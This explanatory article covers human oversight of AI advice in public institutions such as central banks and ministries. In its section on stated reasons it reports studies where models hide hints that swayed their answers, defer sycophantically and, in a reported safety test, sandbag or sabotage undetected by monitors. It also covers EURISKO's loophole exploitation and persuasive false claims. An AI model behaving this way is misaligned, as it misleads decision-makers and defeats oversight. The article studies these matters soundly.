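# Human oversight of AI advice in public institutions

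## AI advice inside a public institution: who produces it and who acts on it

Human oversight of AI advice means checking, questioning and, where needed, rejecting analysis that an artificial intelligence (AI) system helped to produce, before a public institution acts on it. In ministries, central banks and regulators, economists, lawyers and statisticians study a question and write up their findings, and a minister, a governor or a board decides what to do. AI systems now do part of the research and writing. The decision-makers still give final approval, but they may rely on a forecast that no economist made by hand, or on a summary of documents that no official has read in full.

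Advice here means a forecast, assessment, summary or recommendation that reaches a person who has to decide. A recommendation names a course of action, such as holding interest rates or refusing a merger. A decision is the act of someone with the authority to commit the institution. AI advice is advice that an AI system produced wholly or partly. A note whose central forecast came from a model counts, even if an official typed every sentence. "Senior official" means the person who decides, or who puts the final advice to a minister or board. "Specialist" means the human expert on the staff who advises the senior official.

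Institutions distinguish advice from decisions when they describe their use of AI. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said that the bank was not using AI to set monetary policy or any other policy, only to support its staff in areas such as research and analysis, as Qiu (2025) reported in *Australia's central bank exploring how AI can affect economy, governor says*. Her statement may be accurate, but the people who set policy read that research and analysis, so the support she described is a form of AI advice.

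### Where the question came from

In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, a VoxEU column from July 2023, Jon Danielsson wrote that junior central bankers were already using ChatGPT for policy work, less than a year after its release. Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, expected AI to creep in even if an institution declared some jobs off limits to it. He wrote that senior decision makers "may be the last to know". *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), which he wrote with Andreas Uthemann, also predicts adoption by stealth.

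He concluded from this that the most senior decision makers must understand how AI advice differs from the advice of human specialists. He argued that they must also shape staffing policy and organisational structure so that the institution uses AI efficiently without risking its mission, the purpose set by law or mandate, such as price stability. The second demand depends on the first, because a governor who doesn't understand how the two kinds of advice differ has little basis for deciding how many economists to keep.

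An earlier VoxEU column, *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, suggested that each central bank might have its own AI engine, perhaps a "BoB" at the Bank of England. One big engine would be easy to notice. The AI use Danielsson described in 2023 was more scattered, and he did not say how many staff were involved.

Since then, much of the informal use has become official. In a February 2026 speech republished by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks), Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a common internal AI platform for all Reserve Bank employees. He said using AI "is not optional" for staff, according to Banking Dive. In Britain, 27% of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them an hour or more a week, as did 50% at the Treasury. These are respondents' own estimates, and they don't show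 how people used the time saved. The heads of these institutions therefore know that their staff use AI, but it is much harder for them to know which number or paragraph in a note they receive came from it.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

A predictive model estimates a quantity or a category from data. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), the BIS's report to the G20 finance ministers, describes the method. Developers feed the model historical data, and the model adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs fit what happened. The aim is to predict correctly on data outside the training set, with less emphasis on how the model reaches its predictions. A decision tree might split people by whether they have a degree, then by years of work, then by industry, so that an analyst can compare the incomes of the resulting groups. A random forest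 combines many such trees, each trained on a different subset of the data. The output is a number or a label, such as a growth estimate, a probability, or a flag on a suspicious bank.

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers, summaries and arguments on request. Because it works by predicting the most plausible next word, it sometimes gives a false but confident-sounding answer, called a hallucination. The BIS expects hallucinations to become rarer but to be hard to eliminate.

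An AI agent is usually a language model with tools and some freedom to act. It works through a task in steps, looking at the result of each before taking the next. An agent asked for a page on rents might find the data, run a regression and write the text. In October 2025 the BIS placed agents in a second, medium-term phase of AI use at central banks, after a first phase of assistants that help staff.

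The differences affect how public bodies acquire each system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations typically train task-specific models in-house, whereas outside suppliers often build the general-purpose ones, which a public body can adopt without its own AI engineers. A predictive model therefore tends to be introduced through a project, with a team that knows what it is for, while a language model can arrive in an update to the office software. Rystrøm and colleagues add that agents shift oversight from judging an output to watching a process while it runs.

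### The path of a policy note

Suppose a central bank's staff have to advise the governor on whether price pressure in services is fading. AI can be used on the raw data before any analyst opens a file. The BIS reports that central banks use a variant of the random forest to find suspect entries in large data sets, and it favours having experts then review what the model flagged. AI can also be used on interviews. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a tool that draws indicators and on-demand insights from 25 years of staff conversations with firms. These conversations inform monetary policy.

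British officials reviewing the water sector used an in-house AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. These are the government's own figures, as relayed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* Twenty-two hours is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can only have checked the themes or a sample. That may be good enough, but a minister who hears that experts checked the results could easily assume they checked every response.

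Central banks also use indicators to "nowcast", that is, to estimate the present state of the economy before the official statistics arrive, and some of these indicators are now built from text. In one application that the BIS describes, a random forest filters social media messages about prices and sorts them into higher inflation, lower inflation or neutral. The daily balance serves as a measure of inflation expectations. In the governor's note, this measure would appear as a line on a chart. Unless somebody adds a footnote, she would not see that a model classified the messages behind it, or how often it got them wrong. That error rate can matter. Even the BIS's own language models, retrained on central bank speeches and research papers, reach only about 90% accuracy in parsing monetary terminology, up from 50–60%.

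Then an analyst writes a draft, starting by looking up what the bank has said before. At the Reserve Bank of Australia, staff can ask RBAPubChat, a chatbot that answers from nearly 20,000 analytical documents, as HRD reported in *RBA closely monitoring AI's impact on economy*. If the chatbot omits a relevant paper from 1994, the analyst and more senior staff may never learn that it exists.

Some of the writing may come from a language model as well. Patsy McGlone, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, asked several departments about this in 2026. The First Minister and deputy First Minister answered that their department had used approved tools to draft and refine briefing materials and to help with research (McGlone, *AQW 44967/22-27*, 2026). The Department of Finance said it had used no AI to draft policy or legislation (McGlone, *AQW 45091/22-27*, 2026). The Department for Infrastructure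 said it holds no information on individual use, and pointed out that Google and Bing now have built-in AI features (McGlone, *AQW 45093/22-27*, 2026). Officials can therefore take a fact from an AI summary in their search results without ever opening a chatbot.

Once drafted, the note has to be cleared. The British version, called a "submission", sets out why the minister must decide, several options with their risks and benefits, and a recommendation, with the evidence in annexes. In *Submissions of authority*, Greenway (2017), a former civil servant, recalls that such papers run a "sign-off gauntlet" of press office, finance, economists, specialists from other professions and special advisers, sometimes for months, without the minister knowing that work is under way. He was writing before language models, and the opacity he complains of was caused entirely by people. The same opacity means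 that the minister cannot see when anyone in the process now uses an AI assistant to condense the paper or write comments on it.

The last step before advice reaches a minister is summarising it. David Davis, a former British cabinet minister, complained to the Institute for Government, in *Making decisions in government*, of receiving a document of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, a one-page summary on top of that, and then his private secretary's handwritten one. Language models can produce such summaries at little cost. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that AI now summarises ministers' briefings in Britain. It draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous, so the claim is credible, but the interviews are little guide to how common the practice is. AI can be used even later, once a speech has been drafted. The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his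 own work, says UK government* reports that a train passenger photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT how to make a finished draft more "emotive". Downing Street said that the speech used none of the suggestions.

Senior officials can also bypass this process by asking AI directly. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker that he uses AI regularly. A head of government who asks a chatbot a policy question gets advice that has had no specialist input or clearance, but at least knows it came from AI.

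Disclosure in an annex would be of limited help because, Greenway says, no minister reads every word of every annex. AI may influence decisions most through the list of options. George Eustice, another former minister, warned in the Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* against submissions that offer three options, two of them senseless and the third the one officials want. Officials could do that long before AI. But if a language model proposed the list and a busy analyst tidied it up, a fourth option may be missing without anyone having chosen to leave it out, and the minister has no way to notice.

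### What the Irish departments allow

Ireland shows how much departments of one government can differ in the AI use they allow. In June 2023 the country's National Cyber Security Centre recommended that public bodies not use generative AI (systems that produce text or images) to answer parliamentary questions or help draft policy. One minister was still citing that guidance in an answer to the Irish parliament in February 2025. In May 2025 the government issued guidelines that allow public servants to draft documents and summarise reports with AI but advise against free tools such as ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* Each department then wrote its own rules or put off doing so. In April 2026 The Irish Times collected ministers' answers to parliamentary questions from the Labour politician Ged Nash.

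| Department | What staff may do with AI | What staff may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | No permitted use stated | Draw up policy documents, speeches or other official documents |
| Foreign Affairs | No permitted use stated | Generate policy documents, speeches or other published documents |
| Finance | Use it as an aid | Generate official content, such as memos for Government |
| Public Expenditure | Initial background research | Generate material for memos, speeches or parliamentary answers |
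| Health | Work with an approved business case, after a risk assessment | Create official documents directly |
| Transport | First drafts of some official documents, which staff review and approve | Draft answers to parliamentary questions or public representations |
| Children | Draft with approved tools, disclosing generated content | Draft without human oversight |
| Enterprise | Research, first drafts, support for decision making | No ban stated; staff remain responsible for all output |

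Nearly all of these rules govern the wording of documents. An official in the Department of Public Expenditure may research a question with AI and then write the memo herself. The minister then gets a memo written by a person, but AI has quite possibly selected the evidence in it. Of the departments in the table, only the Department of Children unconditionally requires staff to disclose generated content, though the Department of Enterprise tells staff to be transparent about significant use.

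The answers are also ministers' statements of policy, and nobody in the exchange measured what staff do. In a statement in eolas Magazine that closely matches what the Enterprise minister had said, the department encourages staff to use generative AI but says it does not record exactly what they use it for. TDs (members of the lower house) asked some 50,000 parliamentary questions in the year to the end of July 2026, nearly a quarter more than the just over 40,400 asked in the same period a year earlier, according to the Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*. Several departments insist that no AI system writes the replies, although their staff have an AI assistant on their desktops.

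### Why decisions about citizens are a different case

Most law and research on AI in government concentrates on decisions about individual people. Typical examples from Rystrøm and colleagues are software that determines eligibility for benefits in American states and a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. They assess such systems against values that fit decisions about individuals. Administrative law in most democracies requires public bodies to give the people affected by consequential decisions reasons for them, so that those people can contest them, and public bodies must not discriminate between people.

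Advice to a senior official rarely leads to a decision about one particular person who could appeal it. A rise in interest rates affects every borrower in the country, but none of them receives a letter to appeal against. Such advice is also hard to audit because it doesn't repeat the way benefits claims do. An agency with 100,000 claims can check a sample, count the errors and compare groups. A central bank governor's note on services inflation is written once, and by the time anyone knows how inflation turned out, many other things have affected it. Requiring a human to take the decision can be a real safeguard in a benefits office, but it adds almost nothing here because a human always takes the decision anyway. The important question is how much of the thinking was done before the note reached the governor.

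The research on caseworkers and risk scores is still useful because it records how people behave when they receive a recommendation from a machine. But anyone applying it to a governor reading a language model's summary needs to explain why the findings should carry over. Rystrøm and colleagues examined a sample of 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

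## How advice from AI differs from advice from a human specialist

Senior officials judge advice partly by what they know about the adviser. A governor reading a note on services inflation usually knows which economist wrote it, how good her last few forecasts were, and that she becomes cautious when data are thin. This way of judging advice relies on facts about people that hold only partly, or not at all, for AI systems. The risk of misreading is greatest with language models because their sentences and arguments look like a colleague's work, whereas few people would mistake a random forest's growth estimate for an economist's opinion.

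### Where the knowledge comes from

A specialist knows things from her training, from the data she has handled, and from conversations that nobody wrote down. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how this matters in a severe financial crisis, when ministers, regulators, judges and the affected firms meet and reveal information that had been confidential or implicit. People use their sense of what the others know and want, and sometimes borrow an idea from an unrelated field. Danielsson and Uthemann's examples of such improvisation include Hjalmar Schacht, the German central banker who squeezed speculators betting against the currency to stop the hyperinflation of 1923.

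A language model draws on the text it was trained on and whatever documents it can search. If the head of a bank tells a supervisor over lunch that depositors are leaving, the model can use that information only if the supervisor writes it down where the model can read it.

The model's advice also depends on which of its documents it treats as reliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models respond to how methodical a source sounds but not to whether its numbers are possible. In the four models compared, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones on the study's measure. Letting the models reason before answering did not help.

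Specialists, like AI models, give more weight to a document with a methods section, and few have time to recompute another institution's figures. But an economist who has worked with the unemployment series for ten years will probably notice a figure that cannot be right. An official can therefore use a model's literature summary as a guide to what the documents claim, but still needs someone who knows the subject to judge which documents to believe. She also needs to ask whom the staff have spoken to, since the model may have had no access to those conversations.

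### Goals and limits left unstated

An economist asked how to bring down measured inflation will not suggest changing the price index to make the number look better, and nobody has to forbid it. Specialists work within many limits like this, and most would struggle to list them all.

Danielsson used EURISKO, an AI program from the 1980s, to illustrate the problem. In his telling, it defeated all its human competitors in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet more manoeuvrable. He wrote that the AI has to be told it can't do this, whereas human admirals don't.

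Douglas Lenat, who created EURISKO, wrote in a 1983 passage that Danielsson and Uthemann quote that the program had found no fundamental rules of fleet design, only "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes that hadn't been foreseen". On his account, the rulebook was at least as much at fault as the program. The comparison with a real admiral is also a little unfair, because no one dies in a wargame and a human player who spotted the loophole might well have used it. The organisers changed the rules to prevent a repeat, but they succeeded only when they told Lenat that he and his program were unwelcome.

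A system that searches for the best score will use whatever the written rules permit, and the people who wrote the rules may discover what they left out only when they see the result. For example, if a ministry asks for the cheapest way to shorten the average wait for a benefits decision, the system could recommend refusing every complicated claim on the first day, which would meet the request as written.

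Language models are less likely than EURISKO to propose something unacceptable, because they have learned from a vast amount of text about what people accept. Danielsson and Uthemann report that ChatGPT gives a nuanced, well-grounded answer when asked whether admirals may sink their own ships. They add that the EURISKO story is well known and was probably in ChatGPT's training data, so they can't tell how it would have answered if the story had not been there. Danielsson's claim that the AI has to be told about norms is therefore too strong for familiar ones, but it remains a fair warning about local ones, such as keeping a promise that the minister made to a coalition partner last month.

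People also exploit badly written targets. Danielsson and Uthemann call this something "humans are experts in", but they note that junior officers would stop an admiral who tried to sink his own fleet without political backing. An AI system that drafts options has no subordinates to stop it in this way. When one of its proposals looks surprisingly cheap, the official should find out what goal and limits the analyst gave it, because the proposal may save money by breaking a limit that nobody mentioned.

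### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Danielsson wrote in 2023 that nobody knows how AI reasons or decides, "nor can it explain itself". Language models now give reasons whenever a user asks, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

One way to test an AI's explanation is to plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question without help and then again with different hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer after a hint in words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint in 69.7%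 of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched for keywords and had three other models vote on unclear cases, gave 82.6%.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
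| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give very different results for the professor, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of him, while Claude Sonnet 4 classified whether the reasoning relied on him. The percentages are therefore rough, but by either method, many changed answers came with reasoning that left out what had changed them.

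Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. By a simple keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many answers may have contained few reasons of any kind, which would leave the reader just as uninformed.

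Policy notes also have to explain why they reject an option, and Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons. Small open models chose between candidates with short profiles and named a fact that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. If the stated reason had affected the choice, this sentence should have shifted it more than an irrelevant sentence of the same length. It did with three models and four candidates, but the result did not repeat with three other models or with six candidates. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the "missing" fact was already in the profile, an error that an official's staff can catch by checking the profile.

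Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also judge an explanation by whether it predicts what happens when the input changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers that a short piece of code produces. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. The researchers then gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effect of such edits better than it could from the transcript alone. Training models on the results of these experiments made them better at predicting their own behaviour, but training them to explain it in their own words gave mixed results.

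Larger models may be better at some kinds of self-explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that they are more successful at proposing an edit to the input that changes their own answer. Young, however, found almost no relation between a model's size and its acknowledgement of hints, so the two abilities appear to be separate.

The written reasoning may also become less informative as models advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry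 out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The overview gives no monitorability figures, but the trade outlet Forkast puts the model's control over its written reasoning at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Writing an inflation note is very different from a sabotage test, but a central bank that relies on reading the model's reasoning could still find that reasoning less useful after the next upgrade. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear a similar problem across the industry, because they expect other companies to copy and extend Astra's looped transformers, a design that allows a model to do more of its work without writing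 it out.

Danielsson's claim is therefore too broad. AI systems can explain their answers, and the explanations often mention what influenced them, but nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether it does so in a given case. Specialists don't always know how they reached their views either. An economist may reach a view first and find the arguments afterwards. Her governor can at least question her over several years and learn how far to trust her reasons, whereas an upgrade can replace a model within months. The reasons a model gives can still be good arguments, and officials should check them as such, but they should not treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

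### How confidence is expressed

A specialist shows how strong her evidence is by calling one estimate solid and another a guess, and a reader who knows her can adjust for her temperament. Many predictive models can similarly attach a margin of error to a number. A language model's tone is a poor guide to the strength of its evidence. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI engines answer even questions for which they have little or no relevant data, and present the result as a confident recommendation.

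AI advice can sound confident without using emphatic language. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems used fewer hedging words than human persuaders, and also fewer words that intensify a claim. This gives their prose an even tone, so a weak statement looks much like a strong one.

An AI model can give an answer without mentioning a doubt that appeared in its reasoning. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a fact needed to solve them. For most models, the possibility that a question had no solution came up very early in the reasoning, yet they declined to answer only a very small proportion of these questions. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

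Human experts also overstate what they know, and ministers who dislike hedged advice encourage them to. But most specialists will tell a governor in private when the data don't support an answer. With a language model, somebody has to ask what is uncertain, which data are missing and whether the question can be answered at all. If a note drafted with AI has no caveats, the official can't assume that none were needed.

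### Persuasion regardless of accuracy

Language models can produce facts almost instantly, faster than even a very good specialist can, and this seems to be the main reason they persuade so well.

In the first of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text chat with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points.

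The researchers later made the AI write at human speed and length, and its advantage over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching, disappeared. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

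Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% with one version of GPT-4o. The false claims do not seem to explain the added persuasiveness, because telling another model to fabricate information raised its error rate without making it more convincing. Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

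The experiments don't establish Dunn's claim that language models are built "not to calculate, but to convince", because the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. A neutral request for a summary may have a much weaker effect, and results from online survey participants may not apply to a central bank board. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The 2025 study also found that a conversation persuaded 41% to 52% more than a written message of 200 words, which suggests that a memo persuades less than a chatbot. The effects also mostly fade. The AI's had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that is too slow to help a board that votes the next morning.

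Telling the reader that AI was involved may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so the plain label added little. It might do more on a policy note, where the reader often can't tell whether AI was involved. But it would probably be more useful to disclose what the analyst asked the AI for. If the analyst asked for the best case for option B, the minister should see that request along with the resulting page.

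Human specialists can also overwhelm a reader with facts, and in the 2026 experiments the number of claims predicted persuasion for human persuaders as well as for AI. But fifteen supporting points used to suggest that somebody had done a fair amount of work, whereas an AI may now have produced them in a few seconds. An official should therefore ask which two or three the recommendation actually depends on.

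### Agreement with the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they appear to want to hear. Young summarises earlier work in which five leading assistants shifted towards answers that users had suggested. Young's experiment tests something close to this with the hint about the Stanford professor, which led the models to a wrong answer in 2,034 of nearly 6,000 runs, or about a third. The hint that appealed to the model's own earlier answer worked in only about 11% of runs, but it was also acknowledged least in the models' reasoning.

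Deferring to a professor is different from agreeing with whoever is asking, and it can be reasonable, since a student who was unsure of the answer might do the same. The exam questions also had correct answers, which a question about the right level of interest rates does not have in the same sense. If anything, that makes the problem harder to spot in policy work, because nobody can check the reply against an answer key.

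People who work for ministers know that a human specialist may soften bad news because the minister has already announced the policy. Professional norms discourage this, though, and some specialists build a reputation for being willing to disagree. A central bank governor can also learn which of her economists tend to agree with her. When she uses a language model, she may not realise that she, or a junior analyst who knows her views, revealed the preferred answer in the question, for example by asking "Why is price pressure in services fading?", which assumes that it is.

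If an official's prompt includes her opinion, a reply that agrees with it is weak evidence that she is right. Asking again in the same conversation may not help much, because the first answer is still part of the model's input. A better check, which takes a minute, is to ask a neutrally worded question in a new conversation.

### No career or reputation at stake

Danielsson pointed out that an institution can question human decision makers in advance about hypothetical cases, and can dismiss them if they fail. He wrote that an AI system "will not care" about being held to account. Its lack of a career affects responsibility for decisions and also changes how an official should read its advice.

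When a cautious economist with twenty years at the bank signs an unusually blunt warning, the bluntness is evidence that she is confident in it, because she would be embarrassed if she were wrong and her colleagues would remember. A language model has nothing to lose by producing the same warning. The warning's strength may reflect the wording of the prompt, and a slightly different prompt might have produced a mild one.

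Career concerns also distort specialists' advice. Specialists may stay close to the consensus because a mistake is safer for them when colleagues made it too, or they may avoid criticising a policy that their own director designed. An AI system has no career to protect, so it could be useful for raising objections that staff are reluctant to raise. That doesn't make it impartial, because a hint can easily change its answer. Before the AI's conclusion goes to a senior official, a named specialist should either adopt it as her own or explain to the official why she won't.

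### One model on many desks

Two economists in the same ministry differ in what they have worked on and whom they talk to, even if they attended the same university and read the same papers. Groups of experts have still been wrong together. But two analysts who use the same language model may submit separate notes that both draw on the model, without either analyst mentioning it.

Dunn reports that the AI used across the British government is built on American and Chinese models, and that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review. If a department had drafted its bid with the model the Treasury used to assess it, both sides of the negotiation would have relied on the same system. Dunn doesn't claim this happened, but the possibility should change how officials treat agreement between teams, because that agreement is worth much less if both consulted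 the same model.

Danielsson also claimed in 2023 that AI "currently has only one representation of the world" while every human has an individual worldview. Taken literally, this claim has not held up well. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue for assigned positions from a politically balanced set of 707 issues, so a single model can argue for very different views. A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same, as when Gemma made its coding error in 26 of 30 attempts. The differences between models are more substantial. In Young's experiment, hints changed the answers of the most easily influenced model in 44.6% of runs and those of the least easily influenced in 20.2%.

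A model can argue either side of a case, as a barrister can, without having two worldviews, because all its answers come from the same training. An institution that buys a single model for all its staff therefore still has the problem Danielsson described. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend using models from several vendors, trained on different data. This helps only to the extent that the models don't share the same errors.

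Danielsson's third claim was that no current or envisioned AI technology could reach the kind of group consensus that people with diverse views reach. In a small counterexample from Young's study, three models from different developers voted on whether a piece of reasoning had acknowledged a hint. Researchers can now set up such panels routinely. However, these models did not discuss anything with each other, and on the professor hint, the method that included their vote differed from Claude Sonnet 4's verdict by more than 40 percentage points. Young did not set out to test whether a majority vote among models leads to better policy decisions.

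A human group differs from a group of AI models in what its members bring to a decision. In the crisis meetings that Danielsson and Uthemann describe, the participants have different duties, interests and private information, and the elected politicians have the authority to redistribute money or change the law. Three models voting on a bank rescue would have no such authority, and they would have the private information only if somebody had written it down for them.

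## Which questions suit AI advice and which do not

How much the weaknesses of AI advice matter depends on the question. An AI system can check whether a bank holds enough capital without information about what its chairman said in private, but lacking that information could ruin the system's advice on whether to rescue the bank. In his 2023 column, Danielsson arranged a central bank's tasks on a continuum, from those that suit AI best to those he would leave to people.

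### From chess to financial crises

Problems like chess are at one end, with a well-defined goal, fixed rules and a finite set of known moves. AI makes much better decisions than people on these problems. It may not even need to be given data, because it can generate its own, such as by playing against itself. Danielsson put three tasks near this end: operating payment systems, monitoring economic activity and enforcing microprudential rules, which govern the day-to-day conduct and risks of individual firms.

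The work of economists with doctorates falls in the middle. It includes forecasting inflation and recommending ordinary interest-rate decisions with a Taylor-type rule, a formula that derives the rate from inflation and the state of the economy. The goals are less clear and the events rarer, but economists have repeated this research for decades within standard frameworks. AI therefore has plenty to learn from, and Danielsson thought it might outperform the staff in future.

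Responses to financial crises and rapidly rising inflation are at the far end. A typical central banker may face such events once in a career. Information is scarce, experts contradict each other, nobody has a list of the possible actions, and the decision-makers may have to set their own objectives.

Inflation appears at two places on this continuum, so the same question can move along it. "Where will inflation be in six months?" was close to routine in 2019 but far from routine in 2022. A governor who has found a model reliable for years has mostly learned how it performs in ordinary times. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) calls this "wrong-way risk": trust in AI grows while conditions are normal, but AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

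### Six criteria for judging a task

Danielsson and Uthemann turn the continuum into six criteria that an institution can check one by one:

- Data: whether the system has enough to learn from, or whether the answer depends on things that no training set contains.
- Mutability: whether the rules stay fixed or the regulator changes them in response to events.
- Objectives: whether people can give the system clear goals and monitor it against them.
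- Authority: whether one official could decide alone, or whether the decision needs a committee or many separate bodies.
- Responsibility: whether people can clearly assign blame for damage to a human. The authors mainly had private firms' AI in mind, but the same difficulty arises when a central bank has to answer for a policy that its own system helped to shape.
- Consequences: whether a mistake would be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic.

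| Criterion | Routine supervision | Assessing inflation risk | Responding to a global financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Ample | Ample for ordinary years, scarce for surges | Very rare or not available |
| Mutability | Very low | Low for the price index, higher for how firms and workers behave | Full |
| Objectives | Mostly clear | Clear for the forecast, less so for the policy that follows | Complex and conflicting |
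| Authority | Single | Staff assess the risk, a committee decides | Multiple and international |
| Responsibility | Clear | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | Moderate | Moderate, but severe if the bank misses a surge | Very severe |

The ratings for supervision and for a crisis come from Danielsson and Uthemann, who do not rate inflation risk separately. The closest task in their paper is routine forecasting, which they give the same ratings as microprudential risk management. Those ratings seem too generous for inflation.

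An AI model can forecast inflation well and still be a poor guide to what an untried policy would do. The reason comes from an argument by the economist Robert Lucas, which Danielsson and Uthemann discuss. Before the 1970s, economists relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in the data in which lower unemployment went with higher inflation. When governments tried to exploit the pattern, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages, and inflation rose without unemployment falling. A model that learns patterns from data can fail in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to do much better than the old statistical models where its training data include similar policy changes, but not where a policy is new.

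The rating for supervision may also be too favorable. Fixed rules are easy for a supervisor's AI to check, but Danielsson points out in his slides that they are an unusually good target for the banks' AI, which can find ways to borrow that don't show up as borrowing in the reported figures. A bank that borrows this way will pass if the supervisor's system only checks compliance.

Danielsson and Uthemann do not say how many bad ratings should rule AI out. It probably makes more sense to apply the criteria to each question an official wants answered than to a whole policy area such as crisis management. During a crisis, for example, somebody still has to add up what ten banks have lent to an eleventh. The data exist, the goal is clear and a colleague can check the total. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves think AI could help run crisis scenarios or find the cheapest way to close a failed bank.

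### The European Central Bank's inflation-risk model

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area based on a main inflation forecast, called the baseline, and an assessment of how likely inflation is to turn out higher or lower. Since the end of 2022, it has used a machine-learning model to help prepare monetary policy, which Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, a post on the ECB's blog.

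The model is a quantile regression forest, a variant of the random forest. It uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. An ordinary random forest would average the inflation that followed past periods resembling the present. The ECB's version keeps the whole spread of those outcomes, so it gives a range as well as a single figure. The range in the blog post runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so inflation should fall inside it about two times in three if the model's probabilities are accurate.

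Most of the ECB's other forecasting models are linear, meaning that a given rise in wages, for example, always has the same proportional effect on inflation. The forest doesn't need this assumption. In *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) found that inflation accelerates markedly once the share of survey respondents who expect higher prices passes a threshold.

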